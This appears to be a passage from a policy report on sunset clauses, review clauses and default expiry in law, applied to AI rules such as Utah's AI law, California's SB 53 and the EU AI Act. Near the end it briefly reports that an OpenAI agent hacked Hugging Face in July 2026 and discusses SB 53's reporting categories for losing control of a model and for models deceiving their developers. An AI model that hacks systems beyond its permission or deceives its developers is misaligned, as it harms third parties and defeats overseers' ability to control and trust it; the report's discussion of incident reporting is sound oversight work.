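*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the lapse has had little effect so far because court authorizations let collection continue until 17 March 2027. That date now matters more than the lapse itself, since the government cannot get another year's authorization without a new law. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the power before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats will control both chambers and more of them will be sceptical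 of it. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes a renewal without major reforms, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them.

The officials who want this power have to keep persuading legislators, and they have twice accepted new limits to keep it, although the nearly six months without a statute could be a reason to distrust expiry dates. The expiry date probably puts more pressure on officials because the agencies value the power highly and cannot easily replace it. When the Export Administration Act lapsed, presidents faced much less pressure because they could use emergency powers instead.

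### A moratorium for space companies

Laws with expiry dates can also limit regulators. In December 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing rules to protect passengers in commercial spacecraft. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, and it could restrict a design or practice that had killed or seriously injured someone on board, or nearly had. Otherwise, passengers would fly at their own risk after the company had told them about the dangers in writing. Congress set the ban to last eight years so that companies could experiment and officials could learn from the flights before regulating.

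When the eight years ended, no American company had begun flying paying passengers to space, so there was little to learn from. In 2012 Congress extended the moratorium to October 2015. In 2014 a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up on a test flight, killing its co-pilot, but the following year Congress extended the moratorium again, to October 2023. Regular passenger flights began in 2021. In May 2024, after several short extensions, Congress moved the expiry date to 1 January 2028, by which time the moratorium, originally set for eight years, will have lasted 23.

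The original argument for delay was reasonable, but Congress should have measured the delay in passenger flights, not years. A moratorium that ended after a set number of flights would have lasted only as long as officials had nothing to study. The same objection applies to the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the US Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Ten years would have been an arbitrary period for AI, and the moratorium's supporters could have asked for more time.

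The FAA would have been free to regulate if Congress had done nothing, so space companies needed Congress to pass an extension each time, and it always did. Congress could put the extensions into aviation and spending laws that it had to pass anyway, which helped. The cyber threat law has survived in the same way. The House's chemical security bill was a standalone bill in July 2023, so one senator's objection just before a recess was enough to stop it. A renewal's chances may depend as much on whether it is attached to a bill that Congress has to pass as on how many legislators support it.

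### Two state laws on AI

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire after only one year. If customers asked, businesses had to tell them they were dealing with generative AI. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, had to say so without being asked. The Act also created a state office for AI policy, which studies new uses of AI and can temporarily relax rules for companies that test products under its supervision.

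In March 2025 the legislature moved the end date to 1 July 2027 and, in a separate law, narrowed the duties. A customer's request now has to be clear and unambiguous. Professionals have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as when someone shares health data or gets medical advice. Businesses can also avoid penalties if the AI system makes clear, at the start and throughout, that it is not human. A third law added duties for mental health chatbots, including limits on advertising and on selling users' data.

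Utah revised its law before it expired and changed its substance. But the legislature meets every year and could have passed the same amendments to a permanent law. After ten months, it also had little evidence of how the original duties worked. The law on mental health chatbots may have come more from the new AI office, which had made the subject its first priority, than from the repeal date. Utah regulated these products more than a year before the European Commission decided, in its annual review of the AI Act, to monitor them. A permanent office assigned to look for problems may have been more useful than the repeal date.

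California chose default continuation with a review clause. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has no expiry date. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report critical safety incidents. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish their safety frameworks. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions in light of technological developments, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

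This duty is more specific than those in the EU AI Act, which sets no separate date for reviewing its training threshold. An obvious first question for California's officials is whether to count the computation used for inference. SB 53, like the EU threshold, leaves it out, although it does count the computation that a developer uses to fine-tune a model after its original training. The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature can ignore.

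### The outcomes side by side

These seven laws show what each outcome of expiry looks like, and that one law can have several. They can't show how often expiry leads to revision or to a gap. Lapses and last-minute votes attract attention, so a hand-picked list will contain too many of them and too few quiet renewals. Estimating a rate would require following every law or rule in a review programme.

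| Law | Term | Outcome by early December 2026 | Length of gap | Substantive change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant security | Three years from 2006, then repeated renewals | Revision in 2014, mostly unchanged renewals, then a gap | More than three years, continuing | Faster approval of security plans and whistleblower protection in 2014; none since |
| Cyber threat sharing | Ten years, to September 2025 | Two gaps and three unchanged renewals | Six weeks, then four days | None |
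| EU message scanning | Three years from 2021 | Extension in 2024, then a gap and a revision | Almost four months | End-to-end encrypted messages excluded |
| Section 702 | Over four years from 2008, then repeated renewals | Unchanged renewals, two revisions, then a gap | Nearly six months, continuing, though collection goes on | Limits on FBI searches in 2018 and 2024; more companies covered in 2024 |
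| Moratorium on space passenger safety rules | Eight years from 2004 | Repeated extensions, now to January 2028 | None of any length | The bar on general passenger safety rules remains |
| Utah's AI law | One year from May 2024 | Revision, with an extension to July 2027 | None | Narrower disclosure duties, and a separate law on mental health chatbots |
| California's SB 53 | No expiry | First yearly recommendations due by January 2027 | Not applicable | None yet |

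## How often are promised reviews carried out, and what do they change?

US agencies appear to review fewer than one in ten of the regulations they must re-examine under Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, the broadest American duty of this kind. The European Commission has been more diligent, but about four in five of the reviews that EU auditors sampled were late. These figures cover whole programmes, so they are a better guide to what usually happens than a few prominent laws.

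Discussions of such programmes often fail to distinguish between doing a review, doing it on time and changing the rule afterwards. The AI Act's first yearly review was more than nine months late and led to no amendment, but it would still be a success if measured only by whether it was completed.

### Section 610 and the missing American reviews

Congress passed the Regulatory Flexibility Act in 1980 to make agencies consider small businesses, local governments and other small organisations. Section 610 requires an agency to review a regulation within ten years if it has a "significant economic impact" on a substantial number of these organisations. The agency must consider, among other things, how much technology has changed since the last evaluation. If the agency never carries out the review, the regulation stays in force.

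No official list shows which regulations are due for review, so researchers have had to estimate the share that agencies review. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* (2008) used agencies' twice-yearly agendas of planned regulations and reviews. In June 2004, agencies listed 416 planned actions that could significantly affect small organisations, but only 35 reviews. In December, they listed 408 actions and 31 reviews, only four of them new. The paper concluded that agencies were reviewing less than 10 percent of the regulations that qualified. This estimate is rough because it compares new regulations with reviews of much older ones.

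A direct check of older regulations gives an even worse result. In 1993 the Departments of Commerce and Health and Human Services and the Small Business Administration issued 37 regulations that they identified as having a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities. By 2005, well past the ten-year deadline, the agencies had not announced a Section 610 review of any of them, though later amendments may have replaced some.

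The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did somewhat better. *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews* (2021), from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, counted 388 completed EPA actions affecting small organisations since 1998, and 46 regulations that the agency had reviewed or was reviewing. That rate of about 12 percent understates the agency's compliance because many of the newer regulations were not yet ten years old.

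Even announcing a review does not always mean one is coming. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1999) examined the 31 announcements in a November 1998 agenda and found that only one appeared to meet all the legal requirements for a notice. Many entries described the regulation as having no significant impact or as already reviewed by the agency.

Agencies avoided reviews mainly by deciding that the duty did not apply. The Act does not define a "significant" impact or a "substantial" number. The EPA once concluded that a regulation costing more than 5,000 small businesses over $5,000 each did not meet the test. Other agencies attributed the burden to the statute behind a regulation rather than the regulation itself. Some asked whether amending a regulation would restart the ten-year clock. If it did, an agency could avoid reviews forever by making a small change every few years.

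Nobody had much power to make agencies comply with Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires the reviews. In 1992 the Small Business Administration asked at least 83 departments and agencies about their reviews. Of the 55 that replied, only 13 had published the required plan, and the Administration had no authority to compel the others. Congress strengthened the right of small businesses to sue in 1996, but the American Action Forum searched for lawsuits over Section 610 and found none.

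Most of the reviews that agencies did announce changed nothing. Of 154 Section 610 reviews between 1997 and 2005, 97 produced no final regulation. Another 26 led to regulations that seemed to increase the burden on small organisations, and 15 to regulations that seemed to reduce it. That is a poor result for a law meant to lighten burdens. If the aim is to keep rules current, changes in both directions count, and about 27 percent of the reviews led to one. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway, since an agency that is already rewriting a regulation can present the work as its Section 610 review. A review that changes nothing may also have reached the right result, if the regulation still works.

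Voluntary reviews seem to be more productive than compulsory ones. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2007 GAO study of nine agencies that completed more than 1,300 reviews of all kinds from 2001 through 2006. The voluntary reviews led to changes in regulations more often. Agencies choose to review regulations they already suspect are faulty, so this difference does not show that compulsory reviews are useless. A compulsory review can cover a rule that nobody has complained about, such as an export control with a gap that chip companies profit from.

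### Late reviews in the European Union

EU legislators include review clauses in most new laws, and the Commission seems to take them more seriously than US agencies take Section 610. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined 133 reviews from 2013 to 2016 by the Commission departments for the environment, industry, home affairs and health. The sample is a better guide to the timing and quality of reviews than to how many the Commission skipped.

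Of 85 reviews that the auditors checked for timeliness, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and just over 16 months for full evaluations. By that standard, the first yearly review of the AI Act was slightly better than usual. Some delays began with national governments that applied a law late or were slow to send information. But the Commission rarely explained a delay to Parliament or the Council, the bodies that would have to decide whether to press for the report.

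A late review can be more useful than a punctual one if the extra time produces better evidence. The Commission's guidance recommends at least three full years of data before an evaluation. That is sensible for most laws, but AI products may be several generations old by the time reviewers report on them. Data can also be missing however long reviewers wait. The auditors checked 102 laws and found that 73 required national governments to monitor how the law was working. Two thirds of the completed reviews acknowledged gaps or other weaknesses in their data.

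The auditors found clear conclusions or next steps in 79 of 88 finished reports. None of the four departments routinely reported on whether it had taken those steps, so the figure measures intentions rather than changes in the law. Within six months, Parliament had reacted to 17 of 77 reports and the Council to 27, for example by putting the report on a committee's agenda, though both may have used other reports later.

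A review can be correct and still have little effect. In November 2013 a Commission review warned that laboratory tests might not represent how much cars pollute on real roads. Two months later the Commission published its analysis for a new law on vehicle emissions without taking the warning into account. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to pollute less during tests than on the road, a scandal known as Dieselgate. AI regulators could make a similar mistake if they rely on a safety test after a review has found that models behave differently in ordinary use.

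Reviews do seem to influence laws that the Commission already wants to change. Of 32 legislative initiatives in its 2017 work programme, 27 drew on earlier reviews. But this figure includes only reviews that preceded a proposal, so it doesn't measure how often reviews lead to one. A legislator would need to know that rate before relying on a review clause.

### Expiry as a penalty for not reviewing

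The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried to make sure reviews happened by having unreviewed regulations expire. Its rule, *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely*, covered most of the department's regulations, including those on food, medicines and public health insurance. HHS issued the rule on 19 January 2021, the day before President Trump's first term ended.

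HHS based its case partly on its own poor record. It had planned 83 reviews of existing regulations in 2012 and had completed 33 by the end of August 2013. In 2019 it used AI to analyse its regulations and found that it had never edited 85 percent of those written before 1990. An unedited regulation is not necessarily outdated, but the analysis also found nearly 300 references to regulations that no longer existed and more than 50 requirements for paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate.

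The department also argued that officials cannot predict a regulation's effects very well when they write it. It cited a 2005 White House study of 47 regulations that compared the expected ratio of benefits to costs with later estimates. The original estimate was within 25 percent of the later one in only 11 cases. It was too high in 22 and too low in 14. The sample was not representative, but most of the regulations dealt with more familiar technologies than AI, so early estimates for AI rules are unlikely to be much better.

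Under the HHS scheme, a regulation would expire at the end of the latest of three periods:

- five calendar years after the year in which the scheme took effect
- ten calendar years after the year in which HHS issued the regulation
- ten calendar years after the year of its last review.

If the scheme had started in 2021 as planned, an unreviewed regulation from 1995 would have expired at the end of 2026, and one from 2020 at the end of 2030. To prevent this, officials had to assess whether the regulation significantly affected small organisations and, if it did, review it under the Section 610 criteria. If they found it needed changing, they generally had two years to change it. The health secretary could postpone each expiry once, for up to a year.

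This differs from an ordinary sunset clause because officials could keep a regulation by completing the paperwork, without a new decision by legislators. If they failed to review it, it would expire. The department told critics it did not intend to let any regulation lapse, but officials who believed that would have felt less pressure to finish their reviews.

The scheme never took effect. Santa Clara County in California and several other plaintiffs sued in March 2021, and the Biden administration postponed the start date while it reconsidered. More than 500 people and organisations had commented on the original proposal, and almost all opposed it. The opponents included large industry and trade associations, even though the scheme was supposed to help businesses. HHS (2022) withdrew the scheme, effective 26 July 2022.

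Workload was the most practical reason. About 12,400 of the department's 18,000 or so sections of regulations were more than ten years old and would have come due in the first five years, or roughly ten every working day. In 2021 HHS estimated that an initial assessment would take 3 to 10 hours, but a year and a half later it raised that to 40 to 100. The higher estimate came from an administration that wanted to drop the scheme, but it is more believable because officials would have had to invite public comments, collect data, consult experts and publish a full analysis for each assessment. HHS expected this work to take staff away from urgent tasks such as the response to COVID-19.

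HHS also concluded that the scheme was unlawful because it would have ended regulations without considering the reasons for each one. No court ruled on this, because both sides agreed to pause the lawsuit. The legal objection was to adding expiry dates to thousands of existing regulations at once. An agency that wants a new AI regulation to expire can explain the date when it issues the regulation, which should be easier to defend.

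Other governments have used automatic expiry for much longer. Under a 2003 Australian law, most federal regulations lapse after about ten years unless the government remakes them. Parliament receives a list of expiring regulations about 18 months in advance, and the attorney-general can postpone an expiry. HHS had no comparable way to warn the public which regulations might lapse.

American states have a more mixed record. Colorado adopted the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, largely because the reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. State sunset laws mostly set end dates for agencies and licensing boards rather than technical rules, so a state could keep an agency without changing its outdated regulations.

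In April 2025, President Trump again turned to expiry dates, ordering several agencies to add them to many of their energy regulations. The first expiry date would be about a year away, and agencies could extend a regulation by up to five years at a time. Officials would have much less time for each decision than under the HHS scheme, which makes hurried extensions more likely.

### How adaptable are the EU's digital laws on paper?

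Laws differ in how much they help officials notice and correct a problem. In *Adaptive Regulation*, Schrepel (2026) checked the text of eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria in four groups. The laws included the AI Act, the Digital Services Act for online platforms and the Chips Act for the semiconductor industry.

| Group | What the criteria cover |
|---|---|
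| Monitoring | Whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether they receive it in real time, and whether computers can process it |
| Triggers | Whether the law names indicators that should prompt a change, sets review dates, and makes reviews compulsory |
| Adaptation | How officials can change the law, where the Commission can do so without new legislation, which parts can change, and whether changes can both tighten and loosen it |
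| Learning | Whether a body has the job of proposing changes, who can start a revision, and whether the law requires consultation and an impact assessment |

Nearly all of the eight laws schedule reviews, typically every three to five years, but their provisions for helping officials act sooner are mostly weaker. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, reported that about three quarters of the laws require some data on their effects, but only two require machine-readable reports. Only the Digital Services Act provides for real-time monitoring, and only for the largest platforms and search engines. Six laws contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that let the Commission decide whether to act. Under all eight, only the Commission can start a formal revision.

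The AI Act does comparatively well. Schrepel considers its combination of yearly and four-yearly reviews arguably unprecedented in EU digital law. The Act also created an AI Board of national representatives, which can recommend changes to the bans and the high-risk list, and an Advisory Forum that contributes outside expertise. The Act provides for more consultation with companies, researchers and civil society than most of the other laws do. Its main weaknesses are that only new legislation can change the definition of an AI system and that providers don't have to send regulators data continuously.

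Judging a law by its text is difficult. In a 2025 essay, Schrepel criticises the AI Act for letting the Commission add high-risk uses but not remove them, although Article 7 allows both. Schrepel also treats the clause on technological change as optional, whereas the Act requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary". The difference may be small in practice, since the Commission decides what is necessary, but another researcher could reasonably have classified the clause as a duty.

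A rule that is well designed on paper may also have little effect. Section 610 would meet several of Schrepel's criteria, since it makes reviews compulsory, sets a deadline and requires officials to consider changes in technology, but agencies ignored most of the reviews. Schrepel also credits the AI Act for the AI Office's method of evaluating risk, which has no deadline.

Schrepel's criteria are more useful for finding where a review process might break down. For instance, because the Commission controls revisions, a national regulator that discovers a new harm cannot force a review. Schrepel suggests letting member states with at least 35 percent of the EU's population demand one. He would also require officials to propose a specific change at each scheduled review or give reasons for keeping the rule unchanged. Under that requirement, the Commission could not have put off a decision on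 companion chatbots just by promising to monitor them.

### Which results apply to AI rules?

None of these programmes shows, for the same set of rules, how often reviews were done, how often they were done on time and how often a change followed.

| Sample | Done | On time | Rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulations due for Section 610 review, estimated from 2004 agendas | Probably under 10 percent | No figure | No figure |
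| 37 US regulations from 1993 | None announced by 2005 | None announced within ten years | No figure |
| 154 Section 610 reviews, 1997 to 2005 | Includes only announced reviews | No figure | About 27 percent, in either direction |
| EU reviews by four Commission departments, 2013 to 2016 | No reliable rate | 16 of 85 | No figure, though 79 of 88 reports gave conclusions or next steps |

The results on missed and late reviews probably apply to AI rules, because the causes are not specific to old regulations. Officials have limited time, reviews compete with more urgent work, and little happens to an agency that misses a deadline. AI rules get more public attention than most of the regulations in these samples, which should make a missed review more embarrassing, but the AI Act's first review was still late.

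The results on what reviews changed are less relevant to AI, since most of the American programmes aimed to reduce the burden of old regulations. Their reviewers looked mainly for requirements that had become unnecessary or too expensive. Reviewers of AI rules also have to look for products and risks that the rules don't cover, so a programme that cut a lot of paperwork might be a poor model for them.

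Workload should be a much smaller problem for AI regulators than for HHS, because a regulator with a few thresholds and definitions can review all of them every year. But each review may take longer. An official can find a broken legal reference with a simple search, whereas deciding whether a training threshold still identifies the most dangerous models requires testing models on both sides of it. If a government promised yearly reviews without paying for those tests, the reports would probably arrive on time but contain little information about what the models can do.

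## How should the default be chosen for a particular AI rule?

An expiry date puts more pressure on officials than a review clause, but it creates the risk of a period with no rule in force. Whether the added pressure is worth that risk depends on the rule, and simple arithmetic helps show which facts about the rule matter most.

### A model with assumed numbers

The model below is an illustration. Its numbers are assumptions and do not describe any real rule.

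Suppose that shifts in AI capabilities make a rule outdated at a rate of λ a year, so a rule that fits the technology today will go on fitting it for 1/λ years on average. After that it stays outdated until officials revise it. Under default continuation they do so at a rate of *r* a year, which means an average wait of 1/*r* years. The share of the time that the rule is outdated is then

λ/(λ + *r*)

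Under default expiry, the rule comes up for renewal every *T* years. Assume for now that officials make real revisions only on those dates, with probability *p*, and otherwise renew the rule unchanged. The calculation needs two more quantities:

- *a* = 1 − e^(−λ*T*) is the chance that a rule which is current at the start of a term goes out of date before the end.
- *x* is the long-run chance that a term starts with an outdated rule. For this to happen, the rule must have been outdated when the last term ended, and officials must have renewed it unchanged. So *x* = (1 − *p*)(*x* + (1 − *x*)*a*), which gives *x* = (1 − *p*)*a* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

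A rule that starts a term outdated stays outdated for all of it. One that starts the term current is outdated for an average of 1 − *a*/(λ*T*) of it. The overall share is

*x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *a*/(λ*T*))

If capabilities shift once a year on average (λ = 1), terms last two years (*T* = 2), and each expiry has an even chance of bringing a real revision (*p* = 0.5), then *a* is 0.865, *x* is 0.464, and the expiring rule is outdated 77 percent of the time. A continuing rule that officials neglect (*r* = 0.1) is outdated 91 percent of the time. If more attentive officials take two years on average to revise it (*r* = 0.5), the figure is 67 percent.

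If each expiry has a 20 percent chance of causing a six-month gap with no rule, gaps average 0.05 years per year. Let *g* be the harm from a year with no rule divided by the harm from a year with an outdated one. The harm under expiry is then 0.77 + 0.05*g*, compared with 0.91 for the neglected rule, so expiry is better only if *g* is below about 2.8. Expiry never beats the attentively revised rule, because 77 percent is worse than 67 percent even without gaps.

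These results are sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the chance of a gap at each expiry the same.

| Change | Time outdated under expiry | Expiry beats the neglected rule if *g* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 2.8 |
| Real revision at every expiry (*p* = 1) | 57% | 6.8 |
| Real revision at one expiry in five (*p* = 0.2) | 90% | 0.1 |
| One-year terms | 61% | 3.0 |
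| Five-year terms | 90% | 0.4 |
| Ten-year terms | 95% | Never |
| One capability shift every five years (λ = 0.2) | 38% | 5.7 |

If most renewals leave the rule unchanged, expiry has almost no benefit to offset the gaps it causes. An even chance of real revision may be too high an estimate, because two of the five renewals of Section 702 since 2012 changed its substance and none of the three renewals of the cyber threat law did. A ten-year expiry period, like the original one in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, is close to useless at this pace, since the rule would be outdated 90 percent of the time even if every expiry led to a full revision.

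The last row shows that, in this model, a two-year expiry helps more when the technology moves slowly, even though people often cite the speed of AI as a reason for sunset clauses. The neglected rule in that row is outdated 67 percent of the time, and expiry cuts this by 29 percentage points, compared with 14 in the first row. When capabilities shift every year, even a good revision is soon out of date, so officials need some way to act before the next expiry.

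### Revisions between expiry dates

The model's biggest omission is that officials can also revise an expiring rule before its date. Utah did this with its AI law. If officials revise the rule between dates just as often as they would have done under default continuation, and the expiry date adds a further chance of revision, the results change considerably:

| Revision rate between dates | Outdated under continuation | Outdated under expiry | Expiry is better if *g* is below |
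|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1 | 91% | 71% | 3.9 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 67% | 56% | 2.2 |

Expiry can now work better than even the attentively revised rule, as long as gaps are not too harmful. A lot therefore depends on whether an expiry date adds revisions or only postpones them. The Pentagon's directive suggests postponement, since its only amendment in ten years was administrative. But this is a single case with an unusually distant date, and officials who have to defend a rule again in 18 months may well behave differently.

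The model has other simplifications, most of which make expiry look better than it is. In the model, a rule is either current or outdated, although most rules go out of date gradually, and a revision always improves the rule. The model also leaves out the burden on companies of not knowing whether a rule will last, and the concessions that supporters may have to make to get a renewal passed.

### Keeping the old rule until a new one is ready

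A legislature can remove the gap by providing a fallback, as California's did in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 1 January 2027, a state agency would have set a new computation threshold. If the agency had not adopted one by then, the old definition would have stayed in force until it did.

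This arrangement is safe, but the agency would lose nothing by being late, so in practice it is default continuation with a target date. In the model's first example, the expiring rule without gaps does better than the neglected one, at 77 percent against 91. But if officials relax because the old rule will survive anyway, and the chance of a real revision falls from one in two to one in five, nearly all of that advantage disappears.

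A fallback could put more pressure on decision-makers if somebody influential disliked it. Suppose the threshold fell by half every year until the agency set a new one. More developers would come under the rule each year, and they would press the agency to decide. But a group able to block the new threshold might prefer the fallback. Safety campaigners, for example, might be happy to see the threshold fall, and a legislator who agreed with them could hold up the agency's budget for setting a new one.

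SB 1047 also had a condition that would have partly updated itself: a model was covered only if it cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations would eventually have cost too little to be covered, without any official having to act. The bill raised the dollar amounts each year with consumer prices, which would have pushed the cut-off slightly higher still. But a formula like this works only if cheap models are safe. If better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model for $50 million, the automatic adjustment moves the cut-off in the wrong direction.

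### Exemptions that expire while the duty lasts

Another way to avoid a gap is to put the expiry date on the exemption, so that the duty applies again if nobody acts.

California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto, has something close to this. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. Developers can then comply with the federal rule instead. If the federal government later weakens its rule so that it no longer qualifies, the Office must revoke the designation, and the state's reporting duty applies in full again.

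However, someone in the Office has to notice the change and revoke the designation. An expiry date would be more reliable. If each designation expired after two years, for example, developers would go back to reporting to the state unless the Office confirmed that the federal rule was still strict enough.

Exemptions can also depend on a model's record. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report that the governor commissioned after the veto, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) suggested exempting a model from some requirements if it has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use. They noted that such exemptions can be permanent or temporary, and can apply automatically or only after a review. Temporary exemptions are better for a technology that changes quickly, because a model that was harmless last year may be more dangerous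 once users connect it to new tools.

The weakness of this design is that companies with an exemption know they benefit from it and can lobby to keep it, as the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties showed. But they at least have to lobby openly and by a known date.

### An updater with a deadline and the power to act

Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", and expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete. They identify three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the rule far beyond its purpose, and agencies may lack the staff or knowledge to update it. To address the legislators' fear, they mainly propose a *purpose clause*, which limits future updates. It might allow an agency to extend a rule to the most advanced models, or to models that materially increase a named risk, but not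 to ordinary chatbots. For the other two obstacles, they recommend reviewing the rule at predictable intervals and giving whoever updates it enough data, expert advice and staff to make quick changes between reviews when necessary.

An earlier version of SB 53 came closer to this design because it let the state's attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. They instead gave the Department of Technology its yearly duty to recommend changes.

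The Department must consider how other governments define similar thresholds, what interested parties think, whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on the definitions but limited the Department's review to those received before 1 June 2026. The report is due seven months later. At METR's long-run rate, the length of task that leading models can complete would double in that time, so the Department should also consider newer evidence. The duty has no end date, according to California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and this makes the duty clearer than the yearly review under the AI Act.

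The European Commission has the power that California's department lacks. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief national governments that September on an update to the AI Act's training threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies. The threshold has apparently not changed since. The Commission has no deadline for deciding, and any decision will displease someone.

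Combining the two arrangements seems better than using either alone. The updater would have until a fixed day each year to change the figure or publish its reasons for keeping it. A purpose clause would limit how far the figure could move. An update would take effect unless legislators blocked it within a few months, as delegated acts do in the EU, so a busy legislature would not hold up routine changes. The Supreme Court has ruled out that kind of veto for Congress, but Congress could still require a waiting period to give itself time to pass a law against the update.

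Tacit extension would suit the updater's own power, as it does the Commission's. Legislators could still stop an updater that went too far by revoking its power. Under the AI Act, a decision to revoke the Commission's power can take effect the day after publication, according to *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*. The yearly duty to decide deals with an updater that does too little.

### Reviews set off by events

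A yearly date can still fall at the wrong time, just as the Pentagon's ten-year date fell nine days before ChatGPT came out. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends "plural triggers" and real-time monitoring, so that officials can respond to events as they happen.

The AI Act already has one such trigger. Under *Article 90* (European Commission), a panel of scientific experts may alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. Those powers have been much stronger since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide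 turnover or €15 million.

But the panel does not have to send an alert, and the Commission does not have to act on one. Each alert also concerns a particular model, so the Commission could deal with ten dangerous models below the training threshold and never reconsider the threshold.

The same information could trigger a review of the rule itself. For instance, if the Commission designated three models below the threshold within a year, it might have 90 days to propose a new figure or explain why the old one still worked. The numbers are arbitrary, but outsiders could count the designations and see whether a review was due. However, the Commission will designate few models if it examines few. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The rule could therefore go unreviewed simply because the unit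 was too busy to examine enough models.

Incidents are easier to recognise than capabilities, but by the time one occurs, the harm may have happened. Capability tests can give earlier warning, though their results depend on who runs them and how hard they try to bring out a model's abilities. A legislature could reasonably let either an incident or a test result start a review. It could also write stricter duties in advance that begin automatically once a model passes a particular test. That would save the time a new law takes, but it would commit the legislature to today's idea of a good test, and AI tests go out of date quickly.

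### Approval before use

For some uses of AI, a legislature may prefer to prohibit everything it has not examined. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposed this for the US government's most sensitive systems. Congress would list protected uses, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country, and ban AI from them by default. The president could ask Congress to approve a specific system. The request would describe the technology, test results, safeguards and who would be allowed to operate it, and Congress would vote on it as an ordinary bill.

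O'Keefe's reason is that soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, but an AI system might do the work of an entire department and obey every instruction. Congress can't foresee every design choice that matters, though it can judge a finished system, much as the Senate judges a nominee. Congress would allow testing and narrow AI systems in advance. Each approval could permit security fixes, forbid riskier new uses and include a sunset clause.

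This default works well when a new kind of AI system appears unexpectedly. The system stays out of the protected uses until Congress has considered it, so a dangerous system does not go unregulated just because Congress is slow. Parts of the law could still become outdated, especially the definition of a narrow system.

The main objection is gridlock, since a Congress that let the chemical security programme lapse almost by accident might never get round to approving a useful system. O'Keefe accepts that this worry is reasonable but thinks that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, some working for each party. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also warns that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee these areas, many of them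 secret. More experts would help Congress understand a proposal, but Congress could still fail to vote on it.

The sunset clauses on approvals could also work less well than hoped. Once an agency has replaced much of its staff with an approved system, switching the system off becomes very difficult. Congress would then face pressure to extend the approval unchanged, as it has with surveillance powers. A sunset clause is more credible while the deployment is small, and O'Keefe suggests that Congress could expand the permitted scale gradually. Case-by-case approval by a legislature would be far too slow for most commercial AI, but it makes sense where the possible abuse is severe, the number of systems is small and the government would otherwise be policing itself.

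### Three sample rules

The designs above can be combined, with different defaults for different parts of the same rule.

| Rule | What continues | What has a deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to report AI incidents | The duty and its current definitions | Permission to follow another government's rule instead | Developers report under the existing definitions |
| A training computation threshold | The old figure, until a new one is ready | The updater's yearly decision | The old figure stays, and the updater has visibly missed its deadline |
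| A temporary waiver of a safety test | The duty to test | The waiver | The duty applies again |

**A reporting duty** should continue by default, because even an outdated one produces some useful reports, while a gap produces none. In the model's terms, *g* is high and could easily be above 2.8, in which case even a neglected duty is better than an expiring one.

The definitions need more attention. Under SB 53, developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Stan reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If nobody was hurt, the hack would not count as a loss of control. It might count under a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but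 only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Legislators could reasonably want to hear about such an event either way. Yet the law requires the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations to cover only which models and developers fall under it, and doesn't require them to cover the definition of an incident. Adding that requirement would take a small amendment. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly summary of incidents, which would be a good time to ask what developers did not have to report.

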